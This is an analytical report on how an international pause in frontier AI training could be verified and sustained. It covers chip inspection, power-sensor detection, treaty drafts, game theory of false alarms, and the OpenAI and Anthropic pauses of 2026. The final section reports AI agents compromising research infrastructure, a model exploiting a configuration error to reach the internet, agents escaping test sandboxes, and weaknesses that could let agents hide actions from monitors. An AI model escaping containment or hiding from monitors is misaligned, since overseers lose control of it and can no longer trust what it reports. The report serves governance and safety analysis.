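### Checking the chips that governments declare

Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors might monitor the declared chips. Each government lists its AI data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors visit, check a random sample of chips against the list, and install cameras so that nobody can remove any. They exempt sites that could not contribute to a large run. Every other operator then has to show that its chips spent so many hours on permitted work that too few were left for a forbidden run.

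Operators could do this in several ways. The estimates in the table assume governments want an agreement as urgently as the United States wanted to respond to the 11 September 2001 attacks. "High" means Scher and Thiergart see no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some invention, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. The times include putting the method into use.

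| Method | What the inspectors need | Feasibility and time |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the chips off | Sight of the power supply | High, under 1 year |
| Slow the connections between groups of chips | Access to the cables and cameras | High, under 2 years |
| Compare power use and other readings with those of approved work | Sensors, and a temporary look at the code | High, under 2 years |
| Repeat part of the declared work elsewhere | Full records, inside a computer that both sides trust | Medium, 1–5 years |
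| Put a sealed monitoring processor beside each chip | Physical access, then automatic reports | Medium, 2–5 years |
| Build chips that can only do inference | Control over chip design | Medium, 1–4 years |

Slowing the connections is probably the best of these for an agreement that has to start soon. The operator divides its chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A group can still serve customers, because text questions and answers contain little data. But groups that train a model together must keep sending each other enormous updates to it over the slow links.

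Scher and Thiergart calculated the traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024. In ordinary training, each group would have to send about 131 gigabytes a second, some 1.5 million times as much as it needs to handle text. They assumed that better techniques could cut the training traffic by a factor of 10,000, to about 13 megabytes a second. Even then, a limit of 125 kilobytes a second would make training about a hundred times slower while leaving enough capacity to handle text.

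Models that produce images or video might not work under the limit, and loading Llama onto a group of chips would take about 75 days. Operators would need short periods of fast connection, and inspectors would have to watch what passed through. Scher and Thiergart expect the equipment to be cheap to develop because most of it already exists. They don't estimate the total cost of inspection, but they list inspectors, site security and the mass production of sensors among the expenses.

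If an agreement limited how capable models may be, as Plan A's moving ceiling would, inspectors would have to test the models and make sure that the developer had not swapped in a weaker one for the test. Scher and Thiergart think that secure hardware could, in principle, confirm with near certainty that the tested model is the same as the one in use. They are less confident in the chips on sale today and in the tests, which may not reveal everything a model can do.

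They conclude that most of the methods they examined need years of development, but that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. They also doubt that any of these methods would work against superintelligent AI, so a pause that began very late in AI development might be impossible to check.

### Six layers of evidence

Since any one method might fail, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose using several at once. They drew on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and they considered uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. They divide the evidence into six layers:

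1. Security features inside the chips record what the chips do. This could give the fullest picture, but governments would have to trust the manufacturers, and might have to replace chips that aren't secure.
2. Network taps copy the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add taps to existing chips, though the strongest versions need new hardware.
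3. Sensors measure power use and similar signals. A separate, secure group of computers then checks that the declared work is genuine and accounts for the total.
4. Whistleblower programmes protect and reward employees who report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. Intelligence agencies use their own spies and intercepted communications.

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. They call the layers largely independent, but the last three all work better when many people know about a violation and some are willing to talk, so a small, loyal team could undermine all three. Baker and colleagues also expect that a determined government could get around the three technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems, including how to detect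 deliberately misleading code and how to build computers that both sides trust.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes are the closest to being ready. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set them up in less than a year. But China would probably learn more about the United States this way than the United States would learn about China. An American engineer who suspects a secret training run can speak to Congress or a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer who speaks out risks prison. Scher and Thiergart suggest guaranteeing asylum and setting up reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance, which would reduce the difference but not remove it.

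Verification can also be abused. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power in whoever controls it. They are particularly concerned about devices that can disable chips as well as monitor them, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve disabling any chips.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which combines many of these methods in one treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

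The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban is strict enough that it would have covered the training of some existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI's researchers chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same number of operations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the draft also sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for post-training.

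Satellites could not enforce a training ban at 10^24 operations, so the draft relies on control of the chips. Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only this one would gather chips in such facilities. The threshold of 16 is consistent with the training limit, because 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations on the assumptions used in the table above.

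Someone could still try to combine many groups of chips that are each under the limit, a problem that MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines. The rule would also affect many people with no interest in superintelligence. For example, a university department with three standard servers of eight H100s each would be over the limit.

The coalition would use company records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to find existing chips. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant controls inside the chips, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

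The draft also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise make the limits on training less effective over time. It would ban work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. For example, a technique for training a model over slow connections would weaken the limit that Scher and Thiergart propose. Interviews and whistleblowers would again provide much of the evidence.

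The restrictions on research are the hardest part of the draft to enforce. Governments have restricted research on nuclear and chemical weapons, but those fields involve dangerous materials that inspectors can look for. A more efficient algorithm needs no special material, and the same algorithm might help a hospital train a model to read scans. Inspectors could question a researcher at length and still disagree about whether the work was forbidden. Yet leaving research out of the agreement would also be risky, because as algorithms improved, a forbidden training run would need fewer and fewer chips.

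MIRI's researchers don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. An appendix to the draft describes how to build up to the full agreement in stages. In an earlier document, Thiergart and Scher, who also worked on the draft, listed the steps that take longest and so need to begin early. These include locating existing chips, monitoring the chip factories, designing secure monitoring processors, building a data centre that both sides trust and protecting model weights from theft. A government could start on several of these without a treaty, for instance by requiring its own cloud companies to report where their AI chips are.

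The draft acknowledges that the United States would lose its technological lead, that everyone would forgo some benefits of AI, and that inspections could leak secrets. It presents all of this as better than a race to superintelligence. The risk of leaks could also prevent countries from reaching an agreement.

### What inspection gives away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why countries so often build weapons that they would be better off agreeing not to build. They argue that monitoring reassures the other side that a country is keeping its promise, but may also reveal how weak the country is or where to attack it. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, they can't make a deal, even though both want one.

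After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq got rid of most of its banned weapons, but inspections thorough enough to prove it would also have revealed how the regime protected itself. Saddam Hussein had some reason to worry. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspection mission to listen in on Iraq's security services.

The problem is in one respect worse for AI, because an inspector with access to a model's weights could copy them, and the copy would work as well as the original. An inspector who examined a Soviet missile in 1988 couldn't take it home. Training code is also sensitive. If Birch's inspector reads Alder's code to confirm that a run is small enough, Birch learns how Alder trains its models. Scher and Thiergart think that during a crisis governments might guard this information as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons.

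Code inspections would make the leader give away more than its rival, as would Plan A's research transparency. The United States, as the leader, would therefore have good reason to resist them, while China might welcome them. The two could more easily agree to count chips, although a count would show how fast each could resume training, and a list of sites would help a saboteur.

How much a developer has to reveal also depends on what its chips may do during the pause. If the chips must be off, inspectors can confirm this almost entirely by checking the power supply, and they learn almost nothing else. But then nobody can use the chips to serve customers, which would be very expensive. If the chips stay on for permitted work, inspectors have to verify that the work is permitted, and most of the conflict over secrets comes from that verification.

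Nuclear negotiators have tried to solve a similar problem with instruments that reveal only the answer to an agreed question. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show a green or red light while hiding the measurements. They built prototypes but never used them under an agreement.

Inspectors could apply the same idea to AI by having part of the declared work repeated. The operator sends its records to a secure data centre, which reruns a sample of the work and reports only whether the results match. Both governments would have to believe that the data centre could not secretly leak information. China might suspect chips designed by an American company, and the United States might suspect anything a Chinese company had assembled. Scher and Thiergart think building computers both sides trust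 could take years.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, from the University of Oxford, describes a design meant to work without such a computer. Glass splitters, which contain no processor that anyone could tamper with, copy the light signals that enter and leave a group of AI chips. The system records fingerprints of the data, short codes that don't reveal its contents but would change if anyone altered it. Inspectors can later check the operator's account against these fingerprints. A gateway device also blocks hidden channels through which information might escape. A demonstration device should cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers, plus fairly cheap parts, which is far less than the cost of a data centre.

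Human inspectors could also do part of this work. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the inspectors might live at the data centre for a while and have limited contact with their own governments. If AI is advancing quickly, the secrets they have seen might be out of date within months or a couple of years, but during a pause the best methods could stay the best for much longer. Keeping AI chips away from military bases and from other sensitive computers would be simpler, and would leave inspectors with fewer secrets to see.

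### How far the tests have gone

The least intrusive approach is to infer what a chip is doing from physical signals such as its power use. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart doubted that this would work against a government unless inspectors had first seen the code and recorded the signals that approved work produced. Several researchers tested the idea in 2026.

Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for signs of training in chip readings that do not expose the weights or training data, and tested the method against five rounds of attempts to defeat it. However, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that current chips provide few readings that an outsider can trust, because a skilled owner can modify the equipment. It proposes giving a chip small tasks and measuring how long they take and how the memory behaves, for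 signs that the chip is busy with other work.

An external sensor can monitor a chip's activity without relying on data the chip reports. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) placed a sensor around a GPU's power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. The detection program learned only what idling and inference looked like, and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short samples of training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When training alternated with inference, it detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip in a large data centre had the same rate, inspectors would receive more false alarms than they could investigate.

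A single meter for a whole site would be cheaper but would reveal less. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of training in simulated power readings. Their method caught at least 96% of runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Only one of the eight disguises they tried worked well. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute samples, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of runs. In small experiments, using this disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%.

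These results are more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart expected, especially because the disguises took substantial extra resources. But one of the two power studies used simulated data and the other used less than a day of recordings. Neither tested disguises designed by a government's engineers, who would have years to prepare. Operators of working data centres also replace chips and bring in new models, so permitted work would keep changing and inspectors would have to record it again.

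Even a perfect detector of training would miss some progress. In reinforcement learning, most of the compute can go to inference, which produces the outputs that the developer then scores. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their limit on connections would not stop a developer from using inference to create training data. A power meter might not show whether a model is answering customers or generating material for the next model. Inspectors would have to look at what the model was producing and where it went, which is the kind of access that developers and governments most want to refuse.

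## How false alarms and time affect a pause

Kimpson's power sensor raised one false alarm in less than nine hours of permitted work. Inspectors would combine many readings before accusing anyone, but some false alarms would remain, and a pause lasting years would give them many chances to occur. A real breach also becomes harder to respond to over time if both sides keep acquiring chips during the pause.

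### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose inspectors check Birch once a month, and each check has a 2% chance of raising an alarm when Birch has kept its promise. The chance that Birch gets through 24 months without a false alarm is 0.98^24, or about 62%, so it has about a 38% chance of at least one. If inspectors check Alder in the same way, there is about a 62% chance that at least one of the two companies faces a false alarm in those two years.

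How much Alder should trust an alarm depends on how likely it already thought Birch was to be cheating. Suppose Alder put the chance at 5%, and a check catches 60% of cheating but also raises an alarm in 2% of innocent cases. In 1,000 such cases, Birch would be cheating in 50, and the check would raise an alarm in 30 of those. It would also raise an alarm in 19 of the 950 innocent cases. So 30 of the 49 alarms would be genuine, and one alarm should raise Alder's estimate from 5% to about 61%. If Alder had started at 1%, the alarm should raise its estimate only to about 23%.

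A 61% chance of a violation is good reason for Alder to ask questions, but Birch would still be innocent in about two cases out of five. A second alarm the next month would raise the chance to about 98% if false alarms in the two months were independent. They may not be, because if a new cooling system at Birch's data centre set off one false alarm, it would probably set off another.

If Alder waits for alarms in two consecutive months before responding, the chance that it responds to an innocent Birch within two years falls from 38% to about 1%. But Alder would then take 4.4 months on average to respond to real cheating, instead of 1.7.

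### Why tit for tat breaks down

Under tit for tat, Alder copies whatever it thinks Birch did last month. Suppose both have paused for a year when a false alarm convinces Alder that Birch has trained a model. Alder trains the next month while Birch pauses. The month after, Birch trains in response, and Alder pauses because Birch had paused. From then on they alternate, each retaliating for what the other did the month before. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for a shared pause, 5 for a company that trains alone and 0 for the other, 1 each when both train), each company averages 2.5 a month instead of 3. Another error may end the cycle, or it may leave both training every month.

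The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in the long run, two such players average no more than if they had chosen their moves by tossing coins. With these payoffs, that average is 2.25. This holds for any error rate below one half, so better instruments delay the decline but don't prevent it.

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that some unconditional generosity can solve the problem without inviting exploitation. Suppose Alder always pauses after a month in which Birch seems to have paused, and after an apparent breach it pauses anyway with probability *q*. If Birch trained for one month and then stopped, it would get 5 instead of 3 that month. The next month Alder would retaliate with probability 1 − *q*, and Birch would then get 0 instead of 3. Birch gains nothing by cheating as long as its expected loss, 3(1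 − *q*), is at least the 2 it gained, so Alder can forgive up to one apparent breach in three. If Birch trained every month, it would average 1 + 4*q*, which is below 3 as long as *q* is less than one half, so one third is the stricter limit.

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give Molander's general formula. *T* is the payoff for training while the other pauses, *R* for a shared pause, *P* for training by both, and *S* for pausing while the other trains:

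*q* = the smaller of (2*R* − *S* − *T*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two terms are 1/3 and 1/2. (The Stanford Encyclopedia gives 25% for these payoffs, but the formula it prints also yields one third.)

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves also describe a 1992 computer experiment by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund that arrived at the same figure. It began with 99 random strategies and one close to tit for tat, and successful strategies spread. Those that nearly always defected did best at first. The one close to tit for tat then overtook them. Much later, the strategy closest to forgiving one defection in three overtook it in turn.

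The one-third rule assumes that the game goes on forever, that later months count as much as the present one, that the payoffs stay the same and that errors are rare. If checks catch only 60% of cheating, the last assumption fails badly. Birch would expect to lose about 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 by training for one month, which is less than the 2 it gains. Alder would already miss too much cheating to deter Birch, so it could not also forgive some of what it caught. It would need better checks or retaliation that lasts longer than a month.

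Forgiveness has also done well in more complicated conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a tournament in which each move had a 10% chance of being altered. Tit for tat came sixth out of 21, behind a strategy that retaliates only after two defections in a row, much like Alder waiting for a second alarm. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that forgiveness also supports cooperation when players take turns, as they do in an exchange of alternating steps.

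Another remedy is contrition, where a player that has defected by mistake accepts one round of punishment without hitting back, and cooperation then resumes. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found that this restores cooperation even faster than generosity when the other players have adapted to errors. Contrition would suit a case where a Birch subsidiary really did start a forbidden run without head office's approval.

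*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) showed that contrition fails when one player misperceives what the other did, as in a false alarm. Suppose Alder wrongly concludes that Birch has broken the pause, and retaliates. Birch knows that it has paused, so it sees nothing to be sorry for and treats the retaliation as a breach. Alder thinks the retaliation was deserved, so it treats Birch's reply as a second offence.

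### Gan's agreement clock

Patience with alarms is safe only while there is still time to respond to a real breach. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) calculates how long that time lasts. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and the preprint's sole author, reports using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says he checked all the output. He stresses that his figures describe a scenario and are not estimates.

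In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means absorbing the leader's ideas. Let *a* be the speed of the follower's own research, *G* the gap between the two, and *δ* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower advances at *a* + *δG*. If the leader halts, diffusion slows as the gap narrows, so the follower closes the last part of the gap almost entirely through its own research. If *a* is constant, the follower catches up in (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

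This is the slipstream effect that ChinaTalk described. Gan takes two figures from the AI Futures Project, which judged that the follower is about six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. These two figures fit together only if diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially provides 81% of the follower's progress.

During the pause both sides stop improving their models but keep adding compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only once a year. The gap between the two sides' models stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to close it with. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. An inspectorate that took ten months to find a breach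 would be fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later.

Gan then asks when two governments would both accept a pause and keep it. In his example each government gets the following payoffs, before it pays for monitoring:

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the other side doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other side advances | 0.6 |

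The governments choose a level of monitoring, *m*, which is the rate per month at which inspectors would find a secret programme. Monitoring reduces each government's payoff by 27*m*. If the response window is *w* months, a government that cheats escapes detection with probability *e*^(−*mw*) and gets a payoff of 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other government restarts its programme and the cheater gets 1.0. Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when *mw* is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

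Each government gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, and neither will pay more than that for monitoring. So *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Monitoring can deter a secret advance and still be acceptable to both governments only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time sets the window, which falls below 6.89 months when the pause is 18.9 months old. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance would cost each government more than it gains from the pause.

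That date moves a great deal when Gan changes his inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the model stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month after a finding | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
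| Both sides carry out the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never |

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values he assigns to survival and control, so a draft treaty should not use his figure of month 18.9. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the date. A breach takes less time the later it starts, as long as compute grows and the models stay frozen.

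Gan's standard of deterrence is also low. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would take about 31 months on average to find a secret programme. Cheating would succeed 68% of the time, and a government would hold back only because the gamble was no better than pausing. To keep the chance of success to 10% or less, the governments would need an *m* of about 0.19 at the start, more than three times what either would accept.

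Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival passes the frozen frontier. In his simulation, a leader that observed a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would fall behind but still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's breach would be decisive only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself.

The threat to restart can also lack credibility if racing is dangerous enough. Gan's main example uses milder risks than the scenario behind it, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a 36-month mutual pause carries a 2.3% chance. Under the scenario's risks, a leader that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join the race, and the follower would know it. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation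 can therefore be supported only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Gan's model assumes that every finding is true. He acknowledges that false findings could make agreement harder, and a rough calculation with his payoffs suggests that the effect could be large. If there is a 38% chance that a false alarm turns the pause into a race, the expected value of pausing falls from 2.5 to about 1.9, which makes cheating more tempting and leaves less to spend on monitoring. The governments would then need a response window of about 25 months, but they have only 12 at the start, so they would never begin the pause.

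### Which conditions could end a pause

Most proposals for a pause cover the limits in much more detail than how to lift them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap training compute, and when the parties should raise the cap. Finke looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None defined a point at which the treaty's job would be done and it would end. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state could leave.

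Finke judges each possible condition by four tests, listed here from most to least important to him. A condition should be accurate, meaning that it tracks whether the danger has fallen, even when companies with money at stake are trying to satisfy it on paper. It should preserve the parties' sovereignty by leaving them a way out if they change their minds. The parties should be able to verify it. It also helps if earlier treaties have used something similar.

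The table gives his ratings for accuracy and verifiability, and adds what the parties would be most likely to argue about.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in the text | Medium | High | Whether circumstances have changed enough to permit an exit under general treaty law |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Whether preparing for the next run breaks the pause |
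| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | Whether the events were extraordinary |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Whether the AI system or its user caused the harm |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Whether the project is global and cautious enough |
| Progress in safety research and society's preparedness | High | Medium | Which experts decide, and what they must decide |
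| Conditions that a new body proposes later | Not rated | Not rated | Whether to accept what it proposes |

The high rating for the verifiability of incidents seems generous. Finke cites a database that counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, but each attribution is a judgement that a government could contest. He also notes that anyone who wanted the pause to continue could deliberately cause an incident. Even a year without incidents would be little evidence about the more capable models that the cap had prevented.

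The results of safety tests can also be disputed. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the test was opened to anyone, several people did so within five days. If one government cited the first trial as a reason to resume training, another that wanted to wait could cite the second.

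Withdrawal clauses have caused trouble before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea used this clause in 2003, citing hostile American policy, and the United States still doesn't accept that North Korea left. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states.

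Finke recommends a five-year term, in which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties hadn't agreed on the conditions by the end, they could extend the term by two years or let the agreement lapse. Any party could withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events. He chose four months because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the parties could react if a country outside the agreement began building one. If no outsider could catch up, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

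This sensibly postpones the hardest argument until people know more. But a party that wants to resume training only has to reject every proposal until the five years are up. Finke suggests the consent of some parties could be enough to move to the next phase, though neither the United States nor China is likely to let others decide for it.

Five years is also a long time in Gan's model. Finke considers a cap and Gan a complete halt, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but compute that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years. The notice period could be a problem much sooner. If a country had to wait four months to restart after discovering cheating, the governments in Gan's model would need almost 11 months of catch-up time, and cooperation would be supportable only until about month 4. The notice period for responding to a breach therefore needs to be much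 shorter than the one for leaving the agreement.

### Responding in steps and revising the limits

A snapback like the one in the Iran deal restores everything at once, which is too strong a response to a single alarm with a 61% chance of being right. Alder could first demand a visit to the site within days. Suppose the visit would catch 95% of cheating and wrongly accuse an innocent company 1% of the time. If the inspectors found nothing, the chance Birch was cheating would drop from 61% to about 7%. A clean result from another ordinary monthly check would lower it only to 39%. If the inspectors found a forbidden run, Alder could resume runs of the same size. It could hold off on restarting everything unless Birch carried on or refused the visit.

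Graded responses also reduce the harm from mistakes. If Alder wrongly matches one small run, Birch has lost little and has less reason to retaliate. Visits are a better way to forgive than Molander's rule, which forgives at random, because a government would find it hard to tell its public that it had ignored an alarm because it ignores one in three.

Consulting before retaliating gives the accused party a chance to explain a new cooling system or a surge in customer demand. Iran and the United States had only just agreed to set up a channel for this when American strikes resumed in July 2026. In the rough calculation above, talks that cleared up nine in ten false alarms would make a pause supportable again until about month 14. If the talks also delayed a restart by a month, the pause would be supportable only until about month 10. The talks therefore need a short deadline, and the inspectors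 need to visit while the talks are under way. The complaints procedure in the Iran deal took about 65 days, which is close to the two-month delay that brings Gan's own date forward to month 10.9.

The terms also have to change as compute grows. Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or scheduling an earlier restart. In his example, the governments need about 70% more monitoring at month 18 than on the first day. They could instead limit the number of new chips to slow this growth, but companies would have less capacity to serve customers.

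Better algorithms similarly weaken a cap over time. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, as in the estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, a cap of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 after a year to keep out equally capable models. Negotiating each reduction separately would give either side repeated chances to stall. The parties could instead write the reductions into the agreement and raise the cap only when both accepted that a safety condition had been met. The limits would then keep tightening during a deadlock, whereas under Finke's terms a deadlock could end them. A party that found the limits too tight could still give notice and leave.

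## Whether outsiders can tell that an AI company has paused

Short deadlines for responding to a breach are useless if nobody outside a company can tell when it stopped or resumed training. OpenAI and Anthropic announced several pauses between July and December 2026, and the public has had to rely on the companies' own statements for most of the dates. All were moratoria, so each company could resume when it chose.

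### The pauses the two companies announced

| Company and date of announcement | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Condition for resuming | Who outside could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 July | Internal access to a model trained for long tasks | Work on new tests | Failures that earlier tests had missed | Better tests and alignment | Nobody known |
| OpenAI, 18 August | From July, research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use internet tools | Workloads that OpenAI had cleared one by one | The Hugging Face attack | Stronger isolation for each workload | METR and Redwood Research reviewed the attack |
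| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, for longer | Smaller training runs and tests | The attack, and signs that its Astra model had critical hacking ability | Hardened systems and wider monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | Nobody known |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Some training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Other training | Two incidents involving its models | Tighter controls on models and networks | METR was to review the incidents |
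| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Security tests using its own agents | A model gained limited internet access | Additional safeguards | Nobody known |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Start of pre-training for its next model, moved from November to January | Release of other models | Securing model weights and improving alignment | Anthropic's own satisfaction with progress | METR's embedded staff, in principle |
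| Anthropic, 30 November | Use of each new frontier model in capability research, for 14 days | Its use in alignment, security and safety work | A first step towards a speed limit | The 14 days have passed | METR's embedded staff, in principle |

OpenAI's summer pauses began on 20 July. The company shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The same day, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed a separate pause in access to a long-running model.

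OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account in August. It described the company's two-week pause in the past tense, though OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. It also said that the summer pause "did not halt all research".

The August account also describes an automatic pause. OpenAI wants its monitors to issue an alert within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much compute as the inference being monitored. A company can reasonably stop on suspicion inside its own laboratory, because a mistake delays its work but doesn't provoke a rival.

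Anthropic's summer pause was harder to follow. On 14 August the company said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Seventeen days later it revealed that it had paused some training for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The pause was probably already under way on 14 August. The two statements are compatible, since a company can pause some training without thinking it has to pause its most capable models. But anyone relying on the first statement would have thought that Anthropic was training as usual.

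A company that reveals a pause only afterwards goes against Osgood's advice to announce the step first, and gives its rivals no chance to match it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

### When OpenAI's September pause ended

OpenAI paused again around 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. On 1 October it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, with internet access barred during training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the length of the pause at 11 days. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident itself to 2 September, which may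 be a misprint for the 20th.)

OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders had no announcement of it for the first 22 days. If Anthropic had stopped training in September to match OpenAI and waited for news of the restart, it would have stayed paused for three weeks while OpenAI trained.

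Outsiders have better evidence of how OpenAI used the time. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found ways to do so, move between systems and reach the live internet. One of the flaws they found was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw. Outsiders can therefore confirm that OpenAI's security tests found at least one real flaw, but not that OpenAI had stopped training while it ran them.

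OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

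### Anthropic's six-week delay

The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November is harder still to observe, because no existing training run stopped. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, the company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January and will postpone it again if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that no security incident, or credible fear of one, prompted the decision.

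Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". He says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. But starting a training run six weeks late may not delay the finished model by six weeks, since Anthropic can prepare data in the meantime and may start with more chips. It can also keep improving its existing models through post-training.

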